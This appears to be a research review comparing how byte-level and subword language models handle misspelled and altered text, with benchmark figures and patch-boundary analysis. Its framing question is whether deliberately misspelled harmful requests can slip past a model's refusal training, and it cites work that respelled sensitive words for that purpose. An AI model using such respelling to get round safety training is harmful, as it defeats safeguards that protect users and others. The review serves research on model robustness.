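Several methods make an existing subword model predict text one byte at a time, without retraining it. These methods don't give it the advantages of a byte-level model, because the network still takes tokens as input.

The methods solve a problem at the end of a prompt. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with OLMo2-1B and the unfinished prompt "Hello wor". The tokenizer splits this into "Hello" and " wor", and the model then gives "ld" a probability of about 0.0005. When the prompt is only "Hello", the model gives the token " world" a probability of 0.03. Typing part of the word makes its completion about 60 times less likely, because the token " wor" was never followed by "ld" in training.

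Phan, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles*, correct this by considering every token sequence that the prompt could turn out to begin. They call these sequences cover encodings. The text of a cover encoding starts with the prompt, and only its last token may extend past the prompt's end. For "Hello wor", one of them is "Hello" followed by " world". The probability of the prompt is then a sum,

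P(prompt) = the sum of P(t) over all cover encodings t of the prompt,

and the probability of the next byte b is

P(b | prompt) = P(prompt followed by b) / P(prompt).

This sum leaves out most of the segmentations that the counting recursion includes. It includes a sequence only if decoding it to text and encoding that text again gives the same tokens. In the paper's toy example, the vocabulary is "c", "a", "t", "at" and "cat", and the tokenizer splits "catt" into "cat" and "t", so the sum excludes the sequence "c", "at", "t", even though it spells the same string.

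The correction makes a large difference when a prompt stops mid-word. Hayase and colleagues cut documents at random points and measured how well OLMo2-1B predicted the next character. With the usual tokenization, the model scored 6.94 bits per character, where lower is better. With their method it scored 0.87, close to the 0.85 the original model achieves when predicting whole tokens. For 100-character prompts, handling the boundary added an average of only 0.72 tokens for the model to process.

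Elsewhere the model's behaviour hardly changes. Phan and colleagues compared token and byte predictions for three models on five general benchmarks, and the scores never differed by more than 2.6 percentage points. Mistral-7B scored 62.1% both ways on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This is the intended result, because the method preserves the probabilities the model assigns to complete texts.

For the same reason, it can't be expected to repair refusals. Hayase and colleagues prove that the sequences in their sum differ only in a short stretch at the end, whose maximum length depends only on the tokenizer. If "doctro" occurs earlier in the prompt, every sequence contains the same tokens for it. In a chat, even the end of the message can vary little, because a special marker normally follows the user's text and ordinary tokens cannot extend across it. The network therefore receives essentially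 the same input as before, and its safety training is unchanged.

A more ambitious method could include the non-canonical segmentations too. Vieira, LeBrun and colleagues (2024), in *From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters*, do this approximately for unfinished prompts. Applied to a complete request, the idea would be to average the model's replies over all segmentations t:

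P(reply | text) = the sum of P(t | text) × P(reply | t).

Calculating this exactly is much harder than counting. The counting recursion can combine all segmentations that reach the same position, because only their number matters. But a language model's probability for the next token depends on all the tokens before it, so each segmentation needs its own calculation. Geh and colleagues prove that even the total probability of a string is #P-hard to compute, so an efficient exact method is very unlikely to exist. Researchers have to estimate it from a sample of segmentations.

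The average would usually be close to the ordinary reply, because Geh and colleagues found that the canonical segmentation typically has nearly all the probability. In *Decoding-Free Sampling Strategies for LLM Marginalization*, Pohl, Cognetta and colleagues (2025) report that much of the remainder belongs to sequences that are almost canonical, for example with one token split in two. Some rare words are exceptions. For the invented-looking "Hypnopaturist", the canonical segmentation had only 0.04% of the probability and another had 99.5%. Misspelled words are also rare strings, so averaging might affect them more than it affects normal text.

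But it could not restore the familiar token "doctor". Every segmentation of "doctro" spells "doctro", so the network would still receive unfamiliar pieces.

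## Noise and misspelling in byte-level, character-level and subword models

A byte-level model doesn't receive text as subword pieces, so it should read misspelled text more easily than a subword model does. In controlled experiments it often does. The advantage is largest for changes in letter case, smaller for missing or repeated letters, and inconsistent for ordinary typos. These experiments all measure how well models understand altered text, not refusals.

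Pagnoni and colleagues describe robustness to noise as a very early motivation for byte-level models. ByteNet, a translation system from 2016, worked on characters. CharacterBERT, from 2020, built a vector for each word from its characters, which improved results on medical text but needed much more computation. ByT5 was more robust to noise and performed about as well as subword models trained on four times as much data. None of the three is built like a current chat model, which uses a single network to predict text from left to right, so more recent experiments are better evidence.

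### Fourteen models that differ only in the tokenizer

TokSuite is the best-controlled comparison. Its 14 models share the same architecture, training recipe and data source, and differ only in their tokenizers. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the table of token vectors. Altıntaş and colleagues also matched the models' starting weights, so a token that appears in several vocabularies begins with the same vector in each. One is a flat byte model that uses ByT5's byte vocabulary but has the architecture of a small Llama model instead of the original ByT5's.

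The main part of the benchmark starts from 40 easy questions, such as "The capital of France is", with four possible answers each. Native speakers translated them into Chinese, Farsi, Italian and Turkish, then altered them in ways that real users might. Most alterations change only the question. The model's choice is the answer it gives the highest probability, adjusted for length in bytes. The score is the relative drop, which is the share of its accuracy on the unaltered questions that a model loses, so lower is better. The table compares the byte-level model with two subword models and with the average of all 14.

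| Alteration | ByT5 (bytes) | Llama-3.2 (subword) | TokenMonster (subword) | Average of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English spelling and grammar | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Spelling and grammar, other languages | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| English noise | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Noise, other languages | 0.18 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| English word forms | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Accents and tone marks, other languages | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
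| Unicode styling | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| All 11 categories | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Overall, the byte-level model lost 22% of its accuracy and the model with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer lost 26%. About two-thirds of that difference comes from languages other than English. The Turkish results fit the fragmentation account. Typing the space one letter late turns "gün sayısı" (day count) into "güns ayısı". The Llama-3.2 tokenizer splits the correct phrase into two tokens and the mistyped one into four, none of which match the original two. In bytes, the only change is that the space and the "s" swap places. The byte-level model's drop was 0.11 for Turkish typos and 0.13 for wrong keys, about half the Llama-3.2 model's 0.22 and 0.26.

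In English, the byte-level model had a clearly smaller drop than Llama-3.2 in only one of the two categories closest to misspelling. That category, spelling and grammar, covers errors that come from not knowing the correct form, such as common misspellings, phonetic spellings and wrong prepositions. The byte-level model's drop on it was the smallest of all 14 models, at 0.04 against 0.11 for Llama-3.2. The other category, noise, covers accidental errors such as slips of the finger and scanning errors. The two models' drops on it were almost equal, at 0.14 and 0.15.

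The byte-level model handled noise better when a character was missing (a drop of 0.09 against 0.17) and slightly better when a space was missing (0.18 against 0.20). It did worse on wrong keystrokes (0.19 against 0.12), on scanning errors such as a zero for the letter O (0.18 against 0.10), and on typos such as "doctro" for "doctor" (0.17 against 0.08). The typo result is surprising because "doctro" resembles "doctor" much more closely in bytes than in tokens.

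These detailed figures are uncertain because the English part of the benchmark has 1,180 examples across 42 kinds of alteration. That is about 28 per kind, so a single question can change a score by about 0.04. The categories in the table have more examples. The byte-level model's advantage over Llama-3.2 was statistically significant on English spelling and grammar, but the difference on English noise was not among the significant results.

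### Smaller drops from lower starting points

The byte-level model also answered fewer clean questions correctly. Its accuracy on the clean English questions was 90%, compared with 100% for Llama-3.2 and 88% for TokenMonster. Multiplying clean accuracy by (1 − drop) gives a rough estimate of how many altered questions each model got right:

| | ByT5 | Llama-3.2 | TokenMonster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean English questions | 90% | 100% | 88% |
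| With spelling and grammar errors | about 86% | about 89% | about 81% |
| With noise | about 77% | about 85% | about 79% |

The Llama-3.2 model lost more in the spelling category but still answered slightly more altered questions correctly.

Although TokenMonster is a subword tokenizer with 32,000 entries built only from English text, it had the smallest average drop in accuracy on a benchmark that covers five languages. Many tokenizers have separate tokens for "hello" with and without a space in front, or with and without a capital letter. TokenMonster avoids many of these duplicates, so it more often represents a word with the same tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect that this consistency explains the result. If so, a better subword tokenizer could provide some of the robustness that people associate with bytes. But TokenMonster's model also had the lowest clean accuracy across all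 the questions (76%, compared with 80% for bytes and 87% for Llama-3.2), which probably explains part of its small drop.

The same caution applies to Phan and colleagues' method for computing byte probabilities from a subword model. Using it on TokSuite's Gemma-2 model reduced the average drop from 0.26 to 0.17, but also reduced clean accuracy from 86% to 65%. The drop for English noise stayed at 0.16. This fits the earlier argument that such a method can't correct how the model reads a typo.

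### Training text, chance and model size

TokSuite trained every model on the same number of tokens, so the byte-level model was trained on less than a quarter as much text as the Llama-3.2 model. That probably explains some of the difference in accuracy on clean text. It may also have made the byte-level model less robust, since training on less text means exposure to fewer typos.

To test whether the amount of training text mattered, Altıntaş and colleagues trained four subword models on the same text as the Llama-3.2 model. The models' average drops ranged from 0.23 to 0.25, close to the earlier results, and the researchers conclude that the amount of text does not explain differences in robustness. But they did not include the byte-level model in this check. It would have needed about 4.5 times as many training steps to process that much text, and the largest increase they tried was from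 100,000 steps to about 162,000. The check makes it less likely that the amount of text determined the outcome of the comparison, but cannot rule this out.

It also shows how much the scores change when a model with the same tokenizer is retrained. For English spelling and grammar, the drop for Gemma-2 went from 0.14 to zero, while the drop for Comma, an ordinary BPE tokenizer, went from 0.05 to 0.15. The new Llama-3.2 model was trained on the same amount of text as the old one, in a slightly different order, and its overall average went from 0.26 to 0.23. In a separate test, three Llama-3.2 models with different random starting weights had averages of 0.24, 0.26 and 0.27, and differed by 0.05 on English noise.

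The byte-level model's advantages over Llama-3.2, 0.07 on English spelling and 0.04 overall, are no larger than some of these changes. The significance tests don't resolve this, because they compare performance across questions, not across training runs, and the byte-level model was trained only once. A real advantage is plausible because the model's results in several categories point the same way, but the size of that advantage is uncertain.

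A larger subword model can achieve a similar improvement. Altıntaş and colleagues trained models with the Llama-3.2 tokenizer at three sizes. As the models grew from 300 million to 7 billion parameters, the drop shrank from 0.14 to 0.05 for English spelling and grammar, from 0.20 to 0.09 for English noise, and from 0.26 to 0.14 for noise in other languages. The largest model was about as robust to English misspellings as the one-billion-parameter byte-level model, and more robust to English noise. Nobody trained a larger byte-level model with the same recipe, so it is unclear whether byte-level models would still have an advantage at 7 billion parameters.

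The researchers conclude that tokenizer design affects robustness more than model size or training time does. Their average gives this some support, since it fell only from 0.26 to 0.22 as the models grew. The results for Unicode styling, which replaces ordinary letters with decorative versions, support it strongly, because the drop stayed near 0.6 at every model size. The researchers acknowledge that noise is an exception, and noise matters more for this report's question.

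Longer training seems to help too. Meta's Llama-3.2-1B uses the same tokenizer as TokSuite's Llama-3.2 model and is about the same size, but trained for much longer. Its drops were 0.04 for English spelling and grammar and 0.08 for English noise, compared with 0.11 and 0.15 for TokSuite's model. The two models differ in their training data, so training time may not be the only cause. Still, an ordinary subword model with a billion parameters can evidently become quite good at reading misspelled English.

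### Matching the text and the computation

Hwang and colleagues avoided the problem of unequal text by training all their main models on the same English web pages, in batches with the same number of bytes. Nearly all the models also used about the same computation per byte. But the architectures differed. The subword models are Llama-style transformers with the GPT-2 tokenizer, while the strongest H-Net groups bytes into patches in two stages. At the larger size, this H-Net has 1.6 billion parameters, compared with 1.3 billion for the subword model. The researchers did not add typos or other noise to the training text.

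They tested the models on HellaSwag, a benchmark in which a model chooses the most plausible of four endings for a short passage. For the altered versions they followed Pagnoni and colleagues, who change the passage, the endings or both in one of five ways:

- All capitals.
- A random mix of capital and small letters.
- Repeating 20% of the characters up to four times.
- Dropping 10% of the characters.
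- Capitals separated by spaces, a style that they call AntSpeak.

Random guessing on HellaSwag gives 25%. Hwang and colleagues therefore measure how much of a model's accuracy above 25% survives the alterations:

robustness score = 100 × (altered accuracy − 25) / (clean accuracy − 25).

A score of 100 means that the alterations did no damage, and 0 means that the model was reduced to guessing. Correcting for guesses is an improvement on TokSuite's formula, but the score still depends heavily on clean accuracy. LlamaByte, a flat byte model in the smaller size group, is a good example:

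| | Clean accuracy | Altered accuracy | Calculation | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subword model | 54.5% | 30.9% | 5.9 / 29.5 | 20.2 |
| LlamaByte | 40.5% | 30.7% | 5.7 / 15.5 | 36.9 |

The published scores differ slightly from the calculation because of rounding. Both models got about 31% of the altered items right, only six points better than guessing. LlamaByte's score is nearly twice as high because it did much worse than the subword model on clean text. A flat byte model takes more steps, so it has to be much smaller to use the same compute, with 210 million parameters here instead of 760 million. The subword model would be much better for careful typists and about as good for people who type badly.

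H-Net also did better on clean text, so its higher score is not an artefact of this kind. The table gives results for the larger models. The last two columns apply the robustness formula to each alteration separately.

| HellaSwag version | Subword accuracy | H-Net accuracy | Subword score | H-Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.0% | 62.2% | 100 | 100 |
| All capitals | 43.0% | 61.7% | 55 | 99 |
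| Random capitals | 28.0% | 44.1% | 9 | 51 |
| Repeated letters | 28.5% | 33.0% | 11 | 22 |
| Dropped letters | 30.7% | 34.7% | 17 | 26 |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 31.6% | 31.1% | 20 | 16 |
| Average of the five | 32.3% | 40.9% | 22 | 43 |

The two changes of letter case account for about four-fifths of H-Net's average advantage. Text in capitals hardly affected H-Net, while the subword model lost nearly half of its accuracy above guessing. A plausible explanation is that the two models encode capitals differently. In UTF-8, "d" is the hexadecimal byte 64 and "D" is 44, and the two forms of every other English letter differ by the same amount. A byte-level model has to learn 26 such pairs, which then apply to every word. A subword tokenizer may split "doctor" and "DOCTOR" into entirely different tokens, so the model has to learn the connection for many words separately.

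The advantage is much smaller when letters are missing. H-Net beat the subword model by 4.0 points on text with dropped letters, but it was already 4.2 points ahead on clean text. H-Net kept only 26% of its accuracy above guessing, and the subword model kept 17%. A byte-level model receives all the remaining letters but still has to infer the word from them.

When spaces separated the capitals, H-Net had no advantage. The subword model probably receives this text as single letters too, so the two models' inputs are similar. In a similar TokSuite test with spaces between letters, the byte-level model also did badly, dropping 0.69 compared with 0.68 for Llama-3.2. Access to individual letters is not enough if a model has rarely seen words written that way.

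Most of the improvement does not depend on H-Net's particular way of forming patches. SpaceByte++, a simpler byte-level model that starts a new patch at spaces and similar characters, averaged 38.5% on the altered text, which is over two-thirds of H-Net's gain over the subword model. A one-stage H-Net with 1.3 billion parameters, the same number as the subword model, averaged 38.6%, so H-Net's extra parameters were probably not the main cause.

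However, H-Net's advantage on letter case may be partly due to the GPT-2 tokenizer used by the model it was compared with. In TokSuite, capitalizing the text caused a drop of 0.21 for the GPT-2 tokenizer, 0.06 for bytes and 0.05 for the Llama-3.2 tokenizer. These figures come from small sets of questions, but they suggest that H-Net would have had a smaller lead over a model with a newer tokenizer.

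### Larger models and more data

Pagnoni and colleagues tested models with 8 billion parameters on the same five alterations, comparing their Byte Latent Transformer with subword models that used the newer Llama 3 tokenizer. The Byte Latent Transformer and one of the subword models trained on the same data, equivalent to a trillion tokens, with the same amount of computation. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, a subword model trained on 16 times as many tokens.

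| HellaSwag version | Subword, 1 trillion tokens | BLT, same data | Llama 3.1, 16 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 79.1% | 80.6% | 80.7% |
| All capitals | 72.9% | 77.3% | 76.5% |
| Random capitals | 55.3% | 65.7% | 65.0% |
| Repeated letters | 57.0% | 66.6% | 61.5% |
| Dropped letters | 53.8% | 58.2% | 57.3% |
| Capitals separated by spaces | 45.6% | 57.9% | 61.3% |
| Average of the five | 56.9% | 65.1% | 64.3% |

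The published average for BLT is 64.3%, but its five scores average 65.1%. The higher figure also fits the eight-point advantage that Pagnoni and colleagues report in their text, so 64.3% is probably a misprint.

With equal data, BLT did better than the subword model on every alteration, although it was only 1.5 points ahead on clean text. This is the strongest evidence that bytes help a large model to read altered text. BLT's lead on text in capitals was 4.4 points, compared with 18.7 for H-Net, apparently because BLT's subword rival was larger than H-Net's, with a newer tokenizer and more training, and had learned to handle ordinary capitals fairly well. BLT's largest lead was on capitals separated by spaces, where H-Net had none. On dropped letters, the two byte-level models had nearly the same lead, at 4.4 and 4.0 points.

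Llama 3.1 nearly matched BLT without reading bytes. It was ahead on capitals separated by spaces, clearly behind on repeated letters, and within a point on the other three alterations. Extra data can therefore make up for most of what a subword model lacks on this test, although it did not in tests of spelling and editing words. The comparison doesn't show that the advantage of bytes disappears with more data, because nobody trained BLT on 16 trillion tokens. The equal-data columns are more relevant to a developer choosing a design for a fixed amount of data. Between a small experimental byte-level model and an existing commercial model, the difference is likely to be much smaller, or absent.

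Altıntaş and colleagues also tested already trained patch-based models on their benchmark, and were surprised to find them less robust overall than their own flat byte model. A BLT with a billion parameters had the same average drop as Meta's Llama-3.2-1B, 0.21, and the same accuracy on clean English questions, 97%. BLT's drop was slightly smaller on English noise (0.06 against 0.08) and slightly larger on English spelling and grammar (0.06 against 0.04). The two models were trained differently, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that BLT is more robust in general.

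Bolmo, a byte-level model converted from a trained subword model, did worse. The 1-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.23 for English noise, larger than that of any of the 14 TokSuite models, and answered only 65% of the clean English questions correctly. The 7-billion-parameter version had a drop of 0.11 and a clean accuracy of 90%. Altıntaş and colleagues suggest that patch-based models learn their own form of tokenization, which may have some of the same weaknesses as a fixed vocabulary.

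The way a model forms patches can affect its robustness even if the input is always bytes. In *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model*, Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues (2026) compared versions of H-Net that differed in how strongly they compressed the text during training. The standard version aims for an average of six bytes per patch throughout training. Their version starts with a target of five and raises it towards 6.5 after 60% of training, because they reasoned that a model can handle longer patches once it understands the text better. They report that it was more robust to altered HellaSwag passages than models with a fixed target. Both kinds of model read the same bytes, so the gain must come from the training schedule or the patches it produced.

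### From reading to refusing

All of this evidence concerns comprehension, mostly in models without safety training. The TokSuite results include four subword models before and after instruction tuning, two from the Llama 3.2 family and one each from Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. In each pair, the drop for English noise was only 0.01 or 0.02 larger after tuning. Post-training on mostly clean text apparently does little harm to how well a model reads misspelled text, at least in these models. Base-model results are therefore a fair guide to how well a chat model will understand a misspelled request, but a much weaker guide to whether it will refuse.

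When a model answers a multiple-choice question or starts a refusal, it compares possible continuations, and a small change in their probabilities matters only if it reverses their order. But the benchmark questions contain many other clues when a word is misspelled. "The captial of France is" still contains "France", and the correct answer "Paris" is spelled normally, so a model can choose correctly without fully recognizing "captial". A refusal may depend much more on a single word, and the model has to produce it without a short list of answers to choose from.

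The position of the errors matters for the same reason. Dropping 10% of the characters in a HellaSwag passage alters about as much text as Aswal and Jaiswal's respellings did, but the benchmark drops letters at random, while Aswal and Jaiswal respelled the sensitive words. Average accuracy on randomly damaged text is weak evidence of how well a model recognizes a particular word that someone has deliberately misspelled.

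As with weak subword models, reading altered requests more accurately could make a byte-level model's answers to them more harmful, unless its refusals also improved.

These results measure comprehension rather than refusals, so they can only suggest where byte-level models might have an advantage. H-Net chose endings almost equally well in normal text and in capitals, so a safety-trained version might also refuse harmful requests in capitals about as often as normal ones. The results give much less reason to expect an improvement when a word has a missing or misplaced letter.

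TokSuite's models would be a convenient starting point for such a measurement. Researchers could give the versions with ByT5 and Llama-3.2 tokenizers the same safety training, then compare their refusal rates on clean and altered harmful requests. The existing benchmark would supply comprehension scores for the same kinds of alteration. Most of the compute would go to training several more models with each tokenizer, since the original ones took three to five days each on a machine with eight H100 processors.

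## How byte-level models bring segmentation back as patches

Patch-based byte models could bring back some of the fragmentation that affects subword models, because editing the text can change where patches begin and end. The amount depends on the rule that places the boundaries and on how much a misplaced boundary harms the model's performance.

### Why models group bytes

In a large transformer, most of the computation happens in feed-forward layers that run once per step. Pagnoni and colleagues point out that cheaper attention, which some earlier byte-level models relied on, does not reduce this cost. The main network has to take fewer steps, and patches make that possible. Most patch-based models process text in four stages:

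1. A small encoder reads every byte and produces a vector for each one.
2. A boundary rule decides which bytes begin a new patch.
3. The main network, which has most of the parameters, takes one step per patch.
4. A small decoder combines the main network's output with the encoder's vectors and predicts the next byte.

The simplest boundary rule is to cut after a fixed number of bytes, as the 2023 model MegaByte does. This rule splits the same word differently depending on where it falls, and one missing letter shifts every later boundary relative to the words. Newer rules place boundaries according to the text. The sentence "Call the doctor today" can show how a typo ("doctro"), a missing space ("thedoctor") and an inserted full stop ("doc.tor") affect each rule's boundaries.

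### Boundaries at spaces

SpaceByte, which Kevin Slagle introduced in 2024, begins a new patch after every space-like byte. A space-like byte is any byte other than a Latin letter, a digit or a continuation byte (the second or a later byte of a longer character). Each patch must contain at least one byte that is not space-like, so consecutive spaces don't each start a new patch. The rule gives the main network a step at the start of each word, which is usually the hardest part to predict. After "Who composed the Magic Flute?", for example, the "M" of "Mozart" is hard to predict but the remaining letters are easy.

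The rule is simple enough to apply by hand. In this table, each patch also includes the space after the word.

| Text | Patches | Steps of the main network |
|---|---|---|
| Call the doctor today | Call, the, doctor, today | 4 |
| Call the doctro today | Call, the, doctro, today | 4 |
| Call thedoctor today | Call, thedoctor, today | 3 |
| Call the doc.tor today | Call, the, doc., tor, today | 5 |

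A typo that involves only letters cannot move a boundary under this rule, but punctuation and spaces can. Putting a full stop or a space between all the letters of "doctor" would turn one patch into six, and the main network would receive the word almost letter by letter. This may help explain why H-Net, which also puts most of its boundaries at spaces, had no advantage over a subword model on capital letters separated by spaces. A Greek or Cyrillic letter inside an English word also adds a boundary, because its first byte counts as space-like.

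### Boundaries where the next byte is uncertain

BLT uses a separate, small byte-level model to find the places where text is hard to predict. At each position i, this model gives a probability p(v) to every possible byte value v, based on the bytes before it. The entropy of these probabilities measures how unsure the model is:

H(i) = − the sum of p(v) × log₂ p(v) over all byte values v.

Two equally likely bytes give an entropy of 1 bit, and four give 2 bits. A new patch begins at byte i if H(i) is above a fixed threshold, so the threshold determines how many patches there are. Vera Zúñiga (2026), in *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute*, found that a threshold of 1.90 bits in a released billion-parameter BLT begins a patch at about a quarter of the bytes in worked math solutions. Pagnoni and colleagues also describe a version that begins a patch where entropy rises sharply from one byte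 to the next.

These boundaries often differ from word boundaries. In Pagnoni and colleagues' example sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" of "George R.R. Martin" is its own patch, and the rest of the name is a single patch because it is easy to predict after the first two letters.

Entropy depends only on earlier bytes, so a wrong letter doesn't cause a boundary in front of itself. In "doctro", the decision to put a boundary before the "r" depends on "Call the doct", just as the decision about the "o" does in the correct sentence. The wrong letter affects later boundaries instead, in ways that are hard to predict. "Doctr" is also the beginning of "doctrine", so the small model might give "i" a high probability, which would keep entropy low and put no boundary before the "o" either. Entropy would probably rise only after "doctro", starting an extra patch at the space.

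In "thedoctor", the "d" appears where the small model predicted a space. This makes the next letter hard to predict, so a boundary would probably fall after "thed" and separate "octor" from its first letter. In "doc.tor", many characters could follow the full stop, so a new patch would probably begin at the "t". All three traces are inferred from the formula, because the real boundaries depend on the small model's probabilities.

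Those probabilities also change with the surrounding text. Repetition makes a word easier to predict, so a word's boundaries may change the second time it appears. Dang and colleagues say that BLT's boundaries can drift on highly repetitive text such as multiple-choice questions.

### Boundaries learned from similarity

H-Net learns its boundaries along with everything else. It assumes that the encoder's vectors change more between units of meaning than within them. For each byte t, it calculates

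p(t) = ½ × (1 − cos(q(t), k(t − 1))),

where q(t) and k(t − 1) are learned linear transformations of the encoder's vectors for the current and previous bytes. The cosine is 1 if the two point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A patch begins if p(t) is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.8 gives 0.1 and no boundary, for example, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7 and a boundary.

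With no other constraint, the model might learn to begin a patch at almost every byte, which would save no computation, or at too few bytes, which would lose information. Hwang and colleagues therefore add a second term to the training error, which they call the ratio loss:

ratio loss = N / (N − 1) × [(N − 1) × F × G + (1 − F) × (1 − G)].

N is the target number of bytes per patch, F is the share of bytes that begin a patch, and G is the average of p(t). If N is 6 and F equals G, the loss is 1 when one byte in six begins a patch. It rises to 1.8 when half the bytes begin patches and to 1.2 when almost none do. Training multiplies this loss by only 0.03, so the constraint is mild. One-stage H-Nets with a target of six bytes ended up with 4.7 or 4.8 bytes per patch. The loss applies only during training, and nothing afterwards limits the number of patches in a particular misspelled message.

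The one-stage H-Net learned to put most of its boundaries at spaces without any instruction. When Hwang and colleagues removed some spaces from a sample passage, the model often still began a new patch between words. So it would probably separate "the" from "doctor" in "thedoctor", although their evidence is a picture of one passage and not a count. They did not show what happens with typos or inserted punctuation. A typo inside a word may leave the boundaries at the surrounding spaces unchanged. But H-Net's rule, unlike BLT's, takes the current byte into account, so it could also put a boundary directly before a wrong letter. An inserted full stop would probably add a boundary, because the model tends to put boundaries at the same bytes as SpaceByte.

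H-Net has some protection against doubtful boundaries. Before the decoder uses the main network's output for a new patch, a smoothing step mixes it with earlier output:

smoothed output = P × new output + (1 − P) × previous smoothed output,

where P is the value of p(t) at the boundary. If P is 0.5, half of the result comes from before the boundary. A typo that produced an uncertain boundary would then do less damage than one that produced a confident boundary in the wrong place.

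### Boundaries copied from a tokenizer

Bolmo is a conversion, so its main network comes from a subword model and expects one vector per subword token. Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Bolmo*, therefore trained the boundary predictor to copy the original tokenizer, and it soon matched more than 99% of the tokenizer's decisions. The formula is H-Net's, moved forward by one byte:

p(t) = ½ × (1 − cos(q(t + 1), k(t))).

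A patch now ends after byte t if p(t) is high enough. The extra byte matters because tokenizers also look ahead. If the predictor uses the "b" in "flowerbed", it can end a patch after "flower" there without having to end one at the same point in "flowers". During generation the next byte doesn't exist yet, so the decoder predicts each byte together with a yes-or-no flag for the end of a patch.

A predictor that copies a tokenizer this well presumably also copies its response to typos, and would split "doctro" into fragments. Bolmo also uses the old vocabulary in its input, adding to each byte's vector the vector of the longest vocabulary token that ends there. At the end of "doctor" this is probably the vector for the whole word, but at the end of "doctro" it is the vector for a shorter fragment. The model still receives every letter, but it loses the familiar word vector, much as a subword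 model does.

*The Right Byte First* (Kim, 2026) measured how often small edits change the number of patches in three such conversions. It used sentences in 17 languages with scripts of Indian origin, such as Thai, Khmer and Odia. Kim made two altered versions of each sentence, one with a different base letter and one with a different attached mark, such as a vowel sign. At least one of the two edits changed the number of patches in 39% of sentences for Bolmo-1B, 38% for Bolmo-7B and 53% for Bwen-8B, which comes from a Qwen model. The share of sentences whose boundaries changed must be at least this high for each model, since a boundary can move without changing the number of patches.

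English might be more stable. Bwen-8B uses about six times as many patches per character in these languages as in English, so there are many more boundaries for an edit to disturb. Kim also did not measure whether the moved boundaries made the models' answers worse. The results do show that a converted model can split text almost exactly where its original tokenizer did. Bwen-8B kept at least 97% of the tokenizer's cuts in each of 18 languages that the tokenizer splits heavily. When Kim removed the added token vectors without retraining the model, the number of patches across all 22 languages in the study fell by nearly half.

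### What a missing boundary costs

The main network can process a patch only once it is complete. Until then, the decoder has to predict bytes using the main network's output for earlier patches. *Scratchpad Patching* (Zheng, Bashlovkina and colleagues, 2026) calls this delay patch lag. This lag suggests that a missing boundary does the most harm where the next few bytes depend on a new calculation by the main network.

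Vera Zúñiga tested this by moving the boundaries in the billion-parameter BLT while leaving the text unchanged. The test used worked solutions to 294 GSM8K problems, which contain 796 calculated results, such as the 10 in "5 * 2 = 10". The model received the correct solution up to each result, and its prediction counted as correct if it ranked every byte of the result first.

| Where patches begin | Share of bytes that begin a patch | Results that begin a patch | Results predicted correctly |
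|---|---|---|---|
| BLT's default boundaries | about 25% | 79% | 76.8% |
| High entropy only | 15.7% | 48% | 47.0% |
| After every "=", then high entropy | 15.7% | 100% | 66.1% |
| High entropy only | 10.6% | 16% | 19.0% |
| After every "=", then high entropy | 10.6% | 100% | 51.8% |
| High entropy plus boundary dependence | 10.5% | 100% | 67.1% |

When few patches are available, the entropy rule skips most of the results. The byte after an equals sign is almost certainly a digit, and a choice between ten digits has an entropy of at most log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. That is below the 3.36-bit threshold for using patches at 10% of bytes. The small model can easily predict that a number comes next, but the main network still has to compute which number.

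Boundary dependence, in the last row, measures how much BLT's prediction error rises when patches become scarce, averaged over each pair of preceding bytes. It can be used to find the results without labelling them. Additional training did not remove the difference. After low-rank adaptation to 10% of bytes, BLT predicted 32.9% of results correctly with entropy boundaries and 72.7% with the combined rule. Models with 54 million parameters trained from scratch predicted 13.9% correctly with entropy boundaries and 35.9% with boundary dependence alone.

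The study also gives an example of a small edit that moves BLT's boundaries. Replacing "=" with "is" before a result hardly changes the meaning, but it makes it less certain that a digit comes next. With boundaries at 10% of bytes, the replacement raised the share of results that began a patch from 19% to 66%.

The problem is much smaller at BLT's default setting, which uses more patches. It also seems to affect mainly calculation, because copied names and values gained only 1 to 3 percentage points from having their own patch. The model always had the correct preceding text in these tests. Without it, BLT solved only about 2% of the problems, even after adaptation.

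Nobody has tested whether the first letters of a refusal are equally sensitive. They depend on a judgment about the whole request, so the decoder probably needs fresh output from the main network to produce them. But a chat model's input normally has a fixed marker between the request and the reply, and developers could make a patch begin there regardless of what the user typed.

### How a moved boundary differs from a changed token

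Patches differ from subword tokens in how they represent text. A typo may move a patch boundary, but the encoder still builds the patch's vector from every letter, which a subword model cannot do. The encoder also passes its vectors directly to the decoder, bypassing the main network.

A typo can also change only the patch boundaries that come after it. Pagnoni and colleagues require that BLT's boundaries never depend on later bytes, and those of SpaceByte and H-Net don't either. Tokenizers don't guarantee this. When Llama 3.2's tokenizer splits "doctro", even the unchanged first four letters reach the model as different tokens than in "doctor".

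Some experiments suggest that exact boundaries don't matter much. Hwang and colleagues trained a version of H-Net that cuts after every six bytes, so a dropped or repeated letter shifts all the later boundaries. It scored 31.2% on text with dropped letters and 29.6% on text with repeated letters, compared with 31.1% and 29.9% for the ordinary one-stage H-Net. This evidence is modest because all four scores are only about five or six points above guessing. The fixed-width model had also seen words cut in every possible place during training, which would have prepared it for shifted boundaries.

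Bao, Leng and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models*, converted a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained its boundary predictor last. The model averaged 64.3% on seven benchmarks with the tokenizer's exact boundaries and 63.5% with its own predicted boundaries. A few wrong boundaries in clean text evidently lower average accuracy only slightly, but misspelled text might produce many more.

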